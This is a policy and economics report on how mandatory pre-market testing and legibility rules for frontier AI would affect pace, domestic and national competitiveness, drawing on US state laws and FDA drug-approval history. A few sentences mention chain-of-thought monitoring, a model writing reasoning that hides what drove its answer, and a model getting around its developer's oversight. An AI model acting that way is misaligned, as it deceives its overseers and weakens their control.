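# How mandatory pre-market testing or interpretability rules affect AI developers' competitiveness

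## What would be required, and three meanings of competitiveness

Pre-market testing is testing that a product must undergo before its maker may sell or release it. Drugs, medical devices and aircraft have long faced such tests. In the past few years, governments have begun to debate similar requirements for artificial intelligence, and some have enacted them. The debate centres on frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Only a few leading developers build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI.

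Related proposals concern legibility, the degree to which a person can follow how a model reaches its output. A frontier model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts step by step. Programmers don't write its rules, and nobody can simply read the reasons for an answer off the weights. Interpretability research studies these internal workings to explain a model's behaviour, and a legibility requirement would legally require some of that understanding.

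Supporters of such rules want to catch dangerous abilities, such as expert help with a biological weapon, before a model reaches the public. Opponents warn that the rules would slow progress, entrench the largest firms or hand the lead to another country. All three warnings are called concerns about competitiveness, but they are different predictions. How plausible each one is depends a lot on what the rule would require.

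### From publication to permission

The lightest requirement is that developers publish their safety practices and follow them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), is an example. Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and that, together with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Such a developer must publish a framework describing how it decides whether a model is dangerous, what safeguards it applies, how it protects unreleased weights from theft and how it responds to incidents. With each new model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment. The act defines catastrophic risk as a material risk that the model will contribute to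 more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

The company largely decides what its framework contains. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) noted in its analysis that the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage the risk. A developer with limited safety practices could therefore comply, as long as it described them truthfully and followed them.

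A somewhat stricter rule requires developers to test their models but lets no one else block a release over the results. The European Union's AI Act comes close to this. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, the act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them but lets them use either their own staff or outsiders. Such testing can still delay a release, because a company that finds a serious problem may choose to fix it first.

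An audit is a review by someone outside the team that built the product. Illinois is the only state that requires large frontier developers to undergo one, every year from 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor examines whether the developer has complied with the act and whether its internal controls work, but does not decide whether any given model is safe enough to sell. *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), a version of the bill from May, includes rules to keep the auditor independent. Neither side may hold a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the findings. The auditor sees unredacted documents, but to protect trade secrets the developer may require that this happen on its own premises and may restrict note-taking. The procedure does not prevent the developer from releasing a model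 during the audit.

Even so, companies have fought audits harder than most other provisions. According to CSIS, New York's legislators removed mandatory outside evaluation from their bill after fierce opposition, and California's did much the same with SB 53 in the summer of 2025.

Approval regulation goes much further, allowing a developer to sell a product only after a regulator has judged the required test evidence sufficient. If the evidence is unclear or the regulator is short of staff, the product has to wait, whereas under the lighter regimes it would go on sale anyway. The schedule therefore depends on how fast the regulator works as well as on the developer's own tests.

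The heaviest requirement would be a regulator's permission before training starts. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) set out many of the options that legislators have since taken up. The strictest was licences for releasing frontier models and potentially for developing them. The paper also suggested risk assessments before training, but called such practices nascent. Before training there is no model to test, so a regulator would have to judge the developer's security, its record with earlier models, and forecasts of what the new model will be able to do. No US state has required permission to train. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have imposed some duties before training, including the ability to shut a model down completely, but would not have required a regulator's approval. CSIS reports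 that even firm European supporters of AI safety would have found that bill too burdensome at the time.

### Three kinds of legibility requirement

A law could demand legibility in at least three ways, and they differ enormously in what they would cost a developer.

The mildest is a duty to explain individual decisions. US credit law already requires a lender that turns down an applicant to give the main reasons, even if software made the choice. The duty falls on the lender, and the company that built the software may not have to change it. Engineers can often produce reasons after the fact, for instance by varying the applicant's income or debts and observing which changes would reverse the outcome. But those reasons may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

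A stricter rule would require developers to keep a model's written reasoning readable. Many current models write out a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that comes before the answer, and a person or a second model can check it for signs of deception or error. To preserve this, a developer might have to give up designs in which the model reasons in strings of numbers that nobody can read, or training methods that reward the model when its reasoning looks harmless. The rule would therefore restrict how developers design and train models, which a requirement to explain a loan refusal does not do. Even under this rule, a model could write readable reasoning that leaves out what determined its answer.

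The strictest interpretability rule would allow only models whose internals people can understand. A points score that a doctor adds up by hand meets that standard, and so does a short decision tree, which is a chart of yes-or-no questions that leads to a verdict. No frontier model meets it, so unless interpretability advances a long way, the rule would effectively ban frontier models for whatever uses it covered.

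The legibility cost is the capability, speed or money that a developer gives up to keep a model legible. It could be close to nothing for the first of these duties and prohibitive for the last. The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois impose none of the three duties. The federal government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 mentions interpretability only as something to invest in.

### A gate on sale and a gate on development

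Most proposals place their checks at release. For a drug, that is nearly the same as a check on use, because a company has little to gain from a medicine it cannot sell. But an AI developer can use an unreleased model internally to write code, run experiments and help build the next model.

Suppose a developer finishes training a model in January and a regulator clears it for sale in April. The developer loses three months of revenue and user feedback, but its researchers have had the model since January, so its successor need not arrive any later. Requiring approval before sale therefore delays products more than research. It also protects the public less than it appears to, because thieves can steal the weights of an unreleased model, and a developer can lose control of a model before selling access to it.

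The state laws make the distinction explicit in their definitions. The amended New York act, published as S8828 (New York State Senate, 2026), defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, unless the third party's main purpose is to help develop or evaluate it. SB 53 defines the word in the same way. Developers must publish a report on a model's risks when they deploy it, so a company that keeps a model to itself does not have to publish one.

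Both laws have separate rules for internal use. A large developer's framework must cover the risks of using its own models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight, and the developer must send the state a summary of its assessments about every three months. These summaries are confidential, though an earlier draft of California's law would have made them public. New York also forbids a large frontier developer to "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. This rule formally restricts development, but in substance it is a registration requirement. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and the penalty for not having one is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees.

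A restriction on development itself, such as a licence to train, would hold back internal research as well as sales. It would cover dangers that arise before release, but it would also burden the developer far more. The added burden depends on how much unreleased models speed up work on their successors, and that speedup has been growing. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how California should carry out SB 53, lists AI that fully automates AI research among the problems the state has yet to address.

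### Pace, domestic position and national position

Pace is how fast developers create and release better products. Domestic position is a developer's standing against rivals under the same rules. National position is the standing of a country's developers against rivals under other rules.

Arguments about AI regulation easily shift from one meaning of competitiveness to another. The Trump administration says that state laws hold back innovation, which is a claim about pace. According to UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*, it also says that fifty different sets of rules would be hardest on start-ups, which is a claim about domestic position. Its wish to beat China in AI concerns national position. Any one of these claims could be right while the others are wrong.

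A made-up case shows how one rule can affect the three kinds of competitiveness differently. A country requires every developer to put each new model through a test that costs $10 million and takes two months. Pace suffers because every model reaches users two months later. A company with revenue of $10 billion spends a thousandth of it on a test, while a start-up with revenue of $20 million spends half, so the large company's domestic position improves even though its products are delayed. The effect on national position depends on the market. Foreign rivals must take the same test to release a model in the country, but they can release at once abroad, where the country's developers fall behind if they hold back each model until it has passed. Those developers might recover some of that ground if foreign buyers trust tested models more.

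A small change in drafting can reverse part of this result. If the law exempts companies with revenue under $500 million, the start-up pays nothing and gains on the large company. California's legislators wrote a similar aim into SB 53, "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Under that law, smaller companies that train a model above the computing threshold don't need a framework, but they must still publish a short report on each release and report serious safety incidents.

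### The law in December 2026

No US state or federal law requires developers to get a regulator's approval before releasing a frontier model. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. He thinks mandatory transparency is the right place to start with a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Ziosi and colleagues call California's approach "trust but verify", meaning that companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, and public bodies get the means to check it. They credit California's law, SB 53, with inspiring the other two.

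New York's version was originally stronger. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 while objecting that it lacked "adequate specificity". In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it into line with California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). California has since taken a step towards outside checks, with laws in September 2026 that set up a framework for independent organisations that can assess AI models and a state registry of auditors, according to Fox-Sowell's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

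The number of models these laws cover is uncertain. Using estimates from the research group Epoch AI as of May 2026, CSIS found only three models above 10²⁶ operations and about fifteen more between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, the range where the EU's stricter duties begin. Such counts depend largely on outside estimates because developers seldom publish how many operations their models used.

Congress may still pass a federal statute. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, observes that members of the Congress elected in November 2026 have shown interest in one, but that it would have to survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation. For now, the federal government tests models by agreement, through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

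| Jurisdiction | Main rule for frontier models | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US federal government | Developers may give CAISI access before release, under a June 2026 executive order and separate agreements | Voluntary |
| California | SB 53: published framework, risk summary at each release, confidential summaries on internal use | Binding since January 2026; outside evaluation optional under SB 53 |
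| New York | Amended RAISE Act: much the same duties, plus a disclosure statement and incident reports within 72 hours | Binding from January 2027; outside evaluation optional |
| Illinois | Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act: similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit | Binding from January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 |
| European Union | AI Act: evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity for the most capable models | Act binding; the Code of Practice that spells out the details is voluntary |
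| China | Security assessment and registration before the launch of public AI services that can sway opinion | Binding |
| Britain | No statute on frontier models; the AI Security Institute tests them with developers' consent | Voluntary |

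## What economic theory predicts

No US law requires a regulator to approve a frontier model before release, so forecasts of how such a requirement would affect American developers rely heavily on economic theory. Economists have studied similar rules for decades, mostly for drugs, banks, trucks and used cars. Some of their models predict that pre-market testing holds firms back, while others predict that some firms benefit. These predictions depend on assumptions that fit AI to varying degrees.

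### Delay and a product's earning life

A product earns money from its launch until something better replaces it. If a mandatory review delays the launch but not the replacement, the developer loses sales for the length of the delay. Suppose a model would sell for twelve months before rivals overtook it. A two-month review leaves ten months of sales, so the developer loses about a sixth of the revenue but still pays the full cost of the research. Because it earns less from each new model, it has less reason to invest in the next one.

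The developer must also pay its staff while it waits. A company with other products can cover this from their sales, but a start-up with only one product has to ask investors for more money. In *Regulating the Innovators*, a study of medical devices, Rogers (2025) models both effects and predicts that small and inexperienced firms respond most when a regulator shortens the wait.

A two-month review removes a sixth of a model's twelve months of sales only if the date when sales end stays fixed. That date is roughly fixed for a patented drug because the patent keeps running during the tests, although US law restores some of the time. A frontier model usually stops earning money when a rival releases a better one. If the rival must pass the same review, its model also arrives two months late, and the first model still sells for twelve months. At an interest rate of 10% a year, receiving the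 same revenue two months later reduces its value by only about 1.6%. A delay that all developers share therefore mainly slows the pace at which users get improvements, while a delay that some developers escape also reduces the sales of those that face it.

### Costs that don't grow with the firm

Testing a model costs much the same whether it has a thousand users or a hundred million, so the cost per user is highest for the smallest developers. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. Proving to the US Food and Drug Administration that a drug is safe and effective is far more affordable for large drug companies than for small innovators. The costs of complying with the banking rules that Congress passed in 2010 led many smaller banks to leave the market.

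Comparing a test's cost with a firm's current revenue can exaggerate how much the test handicaps the firm. If investors could tell which start-ups had good models, they would pay for any test that cost less than the model was likely to earn. The test keeps a good model off the market when investors can't tell that it's good, or when its expected profit is less than the test costs. Which companies pay the most also depends on how the law is written. A fee for each model may cost a large company that releases ten models a year more in total than a smaller company that releases fewer, whereas a requirement to set up a compliance department costs the most for a company that doesn't already have one.

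### Why a large firm might welcome a rule

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. He reasoned that an industry with political influence would seek rules rather than cash because a subsidy attracts new firms, which share it until little is left for anyone, whereas a limit on entry keeps them out. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which then licensed US airlines, had not admitted a new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. A regulator that decides which frontier models may go on sale would have a similar power over entry, even if legislators had created it purely for safety.

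Stigler also saw limits to this power. Small firms often have more influence in politics than in the market, as reflected in the 1959 US oil import quotas. The smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily oil use, and the largest received 3.8%. California's lighter duties for AI companies with less than $500 million in revenue follow a similar pattern.

A more basic objection is that industries often fight new regulation. ProMarket (2021), a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, concludes that this happens too often for Stigler's theory to explain how regulation begins. AI companies' resistance to mandatory audits in New York and California supports the objection, since they are unlikely to have fought a rule they expected to profit from. But a rule that large firms opposed could still protect them once in force.

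Large firms may not need political influence to win faster approval from a regulator. Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues (2004), in *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?*, analysed 766 new drugs that companies submitted to the FDA between 1979 and 2000. They attributed 30–55% of large firms' advantage in approval times to the agency's familiarity with those firms. Familiarity and the agency's tendency to hurry the first drugs for a disease together explained as much as 70%. They found no consistent evidence that political influence mattered. An AI regulator could likewise come to know the leading developers best and review their models fastest.

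Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, worked out when a firm gains from a rule that costs it money too. Their model has one dominant firm, which sets the price, and many small rivals, each of which sells until making one more unit would cost more than that price. If a rule raises the rivals' costs, they sell less at any given price. More customers are left for the dominant firm, which can then charge more. It gains if the price at which it can sell its original output rises by more than its own average cost. In symbols, the rule pays if

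ΔAC < ΔMC ÷ [1 + e ÷ ((1 − s) × f)]

where ΔAC is the rise in the dominant firm's average cost, ΔMC is the rise in what one more unit costs its rivals, and s is its market share. The letter e stands for the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1%, and f for the percentage by which rivals expand their sales. If the dominant firm has half the market, e is 1 and f is 2, the bracket equals 2. The firm then gains from any rule that costs it less than half as much per unit as it costs its rivals. If buyers would leave at the slightest price rise, e is enormous and the firm can't gain this way.

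Salop and Scheffman's model fits AI loosely because it concerns costs that rise with each unit sold. Most early work on the subject did too, according to Hviid and Olczak's *Raising rivals' fixed costs*. A test before release is mostly a one-off cost. It doesn't make answering another question more expensive, so a rival that has paid for the test has no reason to sell less. The leader benefits only if the cost drives a rival out or deters a new one, a case Salop and Scheffman also consider.

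No single firm dominates the frontier. Several leading developers would pay about the same for the required test, which would protect them from smaller companies but not from each other. That protection would be weak if customers could switch to a foreign model that the rule didn't cover.

### Tests that win customers

A test can also increase sales if buyers can't judge a product for themselves. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed how badly a market can work without that knowledge. In his example, the quality of used cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. Owners value a car at its quality and buyers value it at one and a half times as much, so every car should be sold. But buyers can't tell the cars apart, so all cars sell at one price. If that price is 1, owners offer only cars worth less than 1 to them. Those cars have an average quality of 0.5 and are worth 0.75 to buyers,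 so buyers refuse to pay 1. At any lower price, owners withdraw the better cars and the rest are again worth less to buyers than the price, so no cars are sold.

A trusted test could solve this problem by revealing quality. *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence* (Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff, 2009) models how approval regulation produces this information. In the model, neither the firm nor the regulator knows the product's true quality, though the firm has the better estimate. The firm would like to sell at once, but the regulator requires stronger evidence of quality, so the firm has to run trials to win approval.

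Suppose the firm estimates the quality at 2 out of 5, or 0.40, and the regulator wants 0.42. A successful trial raises the estimate to 3 out of 6, or 0.50, and a failure lowers it to 2 out of 6, or 0.33. The regulator still approves some products it should reject and rejects some it should approve, because it can't see the firm's starting estimate. But everyone learns more about the product than if the firm had been free to sell it without a trial.

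Carpenter and colleagues then showed that buyers with this information try new products more readily and switch sooner to better ones, even if the regulator does little to improve quality. Buyers also switch sooner to cheaper products. That could help newcomers, because a start-up that passes the same test as a famous company no longer has to rely on customers trusting an unknown name. The test's cost and the confidence it creates could therefore have opposite effects on a developer's domestic position.

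These gains require that the trials be a fair sample of how the product performs, that the results reach buyers cheaply, and that buyers trust the regulator. A developer that trained its AI on the test questions would break the first condition. The economic model leaves out many of the costs of regulation, and it is not offered as a sufficient case for an FDA-style system in other industries.

Business customers can try an AI model on their own work before they commit to it, so its ordinary abilities are much less hidden than the faults of a used car. Security flaws are harder to spot, and a certificate that covered those might well win sales. But the catastrophes that frontier AI laws address would mostly harm people other than the customer. A company that wants help with its accounts gains little from proof that the model won't help a stranger make a weapon, and may not pay extra for it.

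### Lawsuits in place of tests

Courts can also make firms careful by ordering them to pay for the harm they cause. A firm that faces only this threat can release its product immediately. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, worked out when the threat makes firms careful enough. A firm spends x on precautions, which lowers the probability p(x) of an accident that does harm h. The best x for society minimises x + p(x)h. But victims sue only with probability q, and the firm can't pay more than its assets, y, so it minimises x + p(x) × q × min(h, y), where min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the assets.

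If victims always sue and the developer can always pay, its expected liability equals the expected harm, so liability alone gives it the right incentive to prevent harm. But if a model does $1 billion of harm, its developer has only $50 million, and victims sue half the time, the developer has an incentive to act as if the harm were $25 million, a fortieth of the true amount.

A safety standard avoids this problem, but the regulator in Shavell's model can't see how dangerous each firm is, so it sets one standard for the average firm. The safest firms then spend too much on precautions and the most dangerous too little. A lower standard combined with liability usually does better than either alone, because the threat of lawsuits makes the riskier firms do more than the standard requires. But if firms could pay for only a tiny part of the harm, liability would add nothing and safety would depend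 entirely on the standard. In a companion paper, *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), Shavell adds administrative costs to the comparison. Courts deal only with cases in which something has gone wrong, whereas a regulator has to check every product.

Liability can fail to make firms take the right amount of care, even when they are rich and victims always sue. *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen, 1987) considers negligence law, under which a firm pays only if a court later decides it was not careful enough. With a new technology, such as genetic engineering at the time, firms can't easily predict how much care a court will require. Firms that are very unsure take too few precautions, because extra ones do little to change their chance of losing. Firms that are only slightly unsure take too many, because a little more care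 greatly reduces that chance.

A minimum standard helps in the first case and adds to the waste in the second. Kolstad and colleagues found that where a standard helps, it should generally be set below the ideal level of care, because liability makes firms exceed the standard. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) later showed that this argument needs one mild extra assumption.

Liability therefore seems least able to replace testing for the catastrophes that frontier laws are meant to prevent. *The Complementary Role of Liability and Safety Regulation* (D'Antoni and Tabbach, 2019) gives another reason not to rely on negligence law alone, which is that money can't fully compensate someone who has died. Liability is a better substitute for testing when the harm is ordinary, such as faulty software losing a customer's data.

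Legal liability affects competition among domestic developers differently from a mandatory test. A large developer has more to lose in court than a start-up that can go bankrupt, but it can bear the fixed cost of a test more easily.

### An illustrative example

In a hypothetical example that considers only timing, company A finishes a model on 1 January and its rival B finishes an equally good one on 1 July. A regulator takes two months to review a model before it can go on sale.

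| Who faces review | A releases | B releases | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 January | 1 July | 6 months |
| Both companies | 1 March | 1 September | 6 months |
| Only A, because B is foreign and exempt | 1 March | 1 July | 4 months |

If developer A is six months ahead of developer B, a two-month review that both must pass leaves A's lead unchanged. A review that only A must pass shortens the lead to four months. If B also had to pass the review to sell in A's home market, A would lose the two months only abroad.

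Suppose each review also costs $50 million. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November, so the review would take about 0.3% of that. A company with quarterly revenue of $50 million would have to spend all of it.

When AI prices are falling, a delay before release does more harm to a developer's competitiveness. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the cost falls by a factor of about 1.5 in two months and 1.9 in three. A developer that has to wait three months could therefore face exempt rivals offering the same performance at about half the original cost. The estimate is an average trend, however, and the delayed developer could use the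 wait to make its own model cheaper to run.

The results depend on whether A can use its model internally during the review. If it can, it can start on the next model in January, and its lead over an exempt B stays at four months in every generation. If A had to wait for clearance before using each model to build the next, the delays would add up, and its lead in released models would fall from four months in the first generation to two in the second and zero in the third. A real developer could do some of the work on the next model without using the one under review, so its lead would shrink more slowly.

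Uncertainty about how long a review will take matters even if the average is two months. Suppose three reviews in four take half a month and the fourth takes six and a half months. A's average lead over an exempt B is still four months, but one time in four A releases two weeks after B. A company that needs to be first, perhaps to win a large contract, may care more about that risk than about the average.

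Certification could make up for some of these losses by increasing sales. Suppose each model supplies all of a company's revenue and would sell for twelve months, but the company loses two of those months to a review that its rivals don't face. Ignoring running costs, a company of Anthropic's size would need about 20% more sales in each remaining month to break even. The company with $50 million a quarter would need 50% more, because it also has to recover the cost of the test. If everyone faced the review and each model still sold for twelve months, the large company would need hardly any extra sales, but the small one would still need about 25% more.

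### Predictions that real cases can test

If delay and fixed costs matter most, lighter testing should bring more new products, especially from small firms and newcomers. Rogers examines whether this happened when the FDA moved some medical devices to lighter rules. If buyers' confidence matters more, stricter testing should increase sales of the products that pass, especially those from little-known makers. In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, Grennan and Town compare devices in the United States and the European Union to measure the costs of testing and the value of the information it provides.

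A mandatory test can lower the number of new products by blocking useless ones or by discouraging good ones, so researchers can't judge the test by that number alone. They also need to know how good the missing products would have been. This difficulty affects any assessment of the 1962 US drug law, including Peltzman's.

If large firms benefit from raising their rivals' costs, we would expect small competitors to leave the market after a rule takes effect, and the survivors' prices and profits to rise. If small firms leave but large firms' profits also fall, the rule probably burdened everyone. If lawsuits can replace mandatory tests, injuries should not increase when a regulator drops a testing requirement, at least among firms that can afford to pay damages. If uneven rules weaken a country's competitive position, companies should launch first where testing is lighter, and companies delayed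 by testing at home should lose sales abroad to rivals that are not delayed.

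## Drug approval after 1962

In October 1962, Congress changed US drug law to make companies wait for the regulator's decision before selling a new medicine. Economists have argued about the consequences ever since. Their studies test several of the theory's predictions, including whether requiring approval slows the introduction of new products and whether large firms gain from it.

### What the amendments changed

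Since 1938, companies had needed to show the FDA that a new drug was safe. According to the FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*, an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the agency intervened. The agency had at most 180 days to refuse.

In 1959 Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee opened hearings on drug prices, where witnesses described companies selling minor variants of old drugs at high prices with exaggerated claims. His bill might well have failed without thalidomide, a German sedative that caused severe limb defects in thousands of babies around the world. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, had kept thalidomide off the American market under the existing law because the evidence for its safety was too weak. But testing before approval had almost no supervision, and the company that wanted to sell the drug had already supplied it to nearly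 20,000 American patients. The FDA later identified 17 cases of birth defects linked to it.

The new law, the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, required companies to prove in controlled clinical trials that a drug was effective as well as safe. A company had to submit a plan before testing a drug on people, and the FDA could change or stop the trials.

The amendments also ended the automatic approval of drugs when the FDA missed its deadline. The agency still had a nominal 180 days to evaluate an application, but a drug now stayed off the market until the agency approved it. In *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) reported that approval took an average of seven months before 1962 and 27 months from 1967 onward, though they called the data crude.

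### Peltzman's estimate

American companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. A new chemical entity is a drug whose active chemical nobody has sold before, rather than a new combination or brand of existing drugs. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman (1973) tried to estimate how many new chemical entities companies would have introduced without the amendments.

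He assumed that companies want a certain number of drug formulas on the market, N\*, which depends on how large they expect the market to be. If they have already developed N formulas, the number of new ones they introduce in a year is

n = k(N\* − N)

where k is the share of the gap that they close each year. To estimate N\*, Peltzman used the number of prescriptions sold and the amount spent on doctors about two years earlier, since a new drug then took about two years to develop. He fitted the equation to the years 1948 to 1962 and found that companies closed about two-thirds of the gap each year. The equation explained 80% of the variation, including a fall from 63 new chemical entities in 1959 to 27 just before the amendments.

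Peltzman then put the later figures for prescriptions and doctors into the same equation. It predicted 41 new chemical entities a year after 1962, about 25 more than companies introduced, and he attributed the whole difference to the amendments. A comparison with Britain provides a rough check. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71.

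Fewer drugs would be welcome if the missing ones were useless. Peltzman reasoned that doctors who had prescribed useless drugs would give them up after seeing the results. But the new chemical entities of 1960–62 had 8.3% of prescriptions in their categories both one year and four years after launch, and their prices fell only slightly. From this he estimated that buyers wasted $0.4 million on each year's new drugs in the first year, while getting benefits worth $43 million more than they paid.

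Before the amendments, buyers initially valued each year's new drugs at $51.9 million a year more than they paid for them. Afterwards, the figure was $9.9 million. Because useful drugs help people for years, Peltzman treated the $42 million difference as a permanent annual loss. At an interest rate of 10%, that loss has a present value of $420 million, or about 8% of a year's drug sales. After allowing for waste and for the possibility that a drug's benefits last only 15 years, he put the net loss at $330–400 million for each year's drugs. He compared the harm to a 5–10% tax on drug purchases, but warned readers not to take the figures too literally.

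The calculation leaves out safety, so preventing another thalidomide would not count as a benefit. In a longer study, Peltzman concluded that the losses from unsafe drugs had also been trivial compared with the gains from innovation.

### Were the missing drugs any good?

The FDA's review of older drugs seems to contradict Peltzman. The amendments authorised the agency to check whether drugs approved between 1938 and 1962 worked, and it hired the National Academy of Sciences to examine the evidence. Thirty panels of six experts assessed about 3,400 products. After further tests, hearings and lawsuits, the FDA concluded that about a third of the drugs were ineffective.

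Part of the disagreement arises because the FDA's review covered all new drugs from the period, whereas Peltzman's main estimate covered only new chemical entities. Before 1962, companies introduced about seven new combinations or duplicates for every new chemical entity. Peltzman acknowledged that the American Medical Association's experts were especially critical of combinations.

His method also depends on doctors noticing when a drug fails, which can be difficult because many patients get better without treatment and each doctor sees only a small number of patients. A worthless drug could therefore keep its market share for years. Controlled trials solve this problem by comparing patients who take the drug with similar patients who don't.

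Peltzman looked at what experts thought of the drugs. Of those it evaluated, the American Medical Association judged 16 of the 80 from 1960–62 to be of doubtful value or no better than a cheaper alternative, compared with 9 of the 94 from 1964–70. This suggests the amendments screened out some poor drugs, although the difference could be due to chance. Hospitals, which often had committees to choose their drugs, at first bought far fewer of the 1960–62 drugs than other buyers did. But four years after launch, those drugs had nearly the same share of sales in hospitals as elsewhere, so Peltzman thought the hospitals had merely been slow to adopt good products.

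Removing useless drugs probably can't explain the whole decline. Even if a third of the 41 new chemical entities a year that Peltzman predicted had been worthless, about 27 useful ones would have remained, and companies introduced only 16. New drugs' share of sales also fell much more than it should have if only marginal products had disappeared. According to Grabowski and colleagues, new chemical entities introduced in 1957–61 accounted for 20% of drug sales at the end of that period, while those introduced in 1967–71 accounted for 5.5%.

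### Britain as a control

A more serious problem is that Peltzman's equation predicts the number of new drugs only from demand, so anything else that changed around 1962 would look like an effect of the law.

Several things besides the 1962 law could explain the fall in new drugs. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the 1970s, argued that the industry had used up many of its easiest research opportunities during the 1950s. The economist Stanley Lebergott thought that thalidomide had made doctors and companies more cautious. He told a Senate hearing that there would have been fewer adventurous drugs even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing". Scientists had also developed better but more expensive ways to test for toxic effects, which companies might have adopted even without the law.

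Grabowski and colleagues compared the United States with Britain to separate the amendments' effect from these other causes. In 1963 Britain began reviewing the safety of new drugs before sale, but it did not require proof that they worked until 1971. Exhausted research opportunities, fear after thalidomide and better toxicology should have affected both countries. They therefore measured how many new chemical entities each country's laboratories discovered and introduced at home per million inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending.

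| Period | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 0.232 | 0.408 |
| 1962–66 | 0.054 | 0.232 |
| 1966–70 | 0.039 | 0.144 |
| 1970–74 | 0.029 | 0.061 |

By 1966–70, research productivity had fallen about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If American productivity would have fallen as much as Britain's without the 1962 amendments, the amendments left it at roughly half of what it would otherwise have been.

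A statistical version of the comparison gave similar results. British productivity fell by about 15% a year in the 1960s. Grabowski and colleagues assumed that American productivity would have followed the same trend without the amendments, and estimated how much further it fell. They found that regulation increased the average cost of a new chemical entity by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3, depending on the method. That was somewhat more than a third of the total increase, so Peltzman was probably wrong to blame the amendments for all of it.

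The true effect could be larger. Many British companies wanted to sell in America and had to meet its rules, so the amendments may have reduced British productivity too. Britain's own safety reviews may have done the same. Subtracting the British decline would then remove part of the effect being measured. But the comparison uses only two years of British data from before 1962, so the starting point is uncertain.

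Britain's later experience fits their conclusion. After Britain began requiring proof of efficacy in 1971, its productivity fell 58% from the 1966–70 level, compared with 26% in the United States.

### Which companies lost

The amendments raised costs for every company, but not equally. Grabowski and Vernon (1977), in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, counted 51 firms that introduced at least one new chemical entity in 1957–61 and only 23 in 1967–71. Some of that fall would be expected because the number of new chemical entities also fell, from 233 to 76. Sales are better evidence of the unequal effect. The four largest drug companies accounted for 24% of the sales of new chemical entities in the first period and 48.7% in the second, although their share of all drug sales stayed at about 26%.

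The four largest firms' sales of new chemical entities rose from about $293 million to $354 million, while all other firms' sales of these drugs fell by 60%. The four largest seem to have kept innovating while many smaller companies fell behind.

*Regulation and Firm Size* (Thomas, 1990) grouped American companies by research spending and used British productivity trends as a control. It found that FDA regulation caused "devastating reductions in research productivity" at smaller firms. Productivity at the largest firms fell only moderately, and, as in the case Salop and Scheffman described, these firms apparently benefited overall because weaker competition increased their sales by more than enough to offset the loss.

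The largest firms gained, but the industry as a whole may not have. Grabowski and colleagues cite David Schwartzman's estimate that the pre-tax return on drug research fell from 22.8% in the early 1960s to 6.6% for drugs introduced between 1966 and 1972. Drug companies therefore had good reason to dislike the amendments, even if some ended up in a better domestic position.

Large firms also won approval faster once they submitted a drug. Carpenter and colleagues found that after 15 months, the FDA had approved over 40% of applications from the firms with the highest sales but only 15% of those from the smallest firms. They traced much of this advantage to the agency's familiarity with large firms. A firm with about six more previous submissions could expect approval roughly three months sooner. The researchers suggest that a familiar firm may keep some of this advantage even if its safety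 record is slightly worse than average, because the regulator has less to learn about it.

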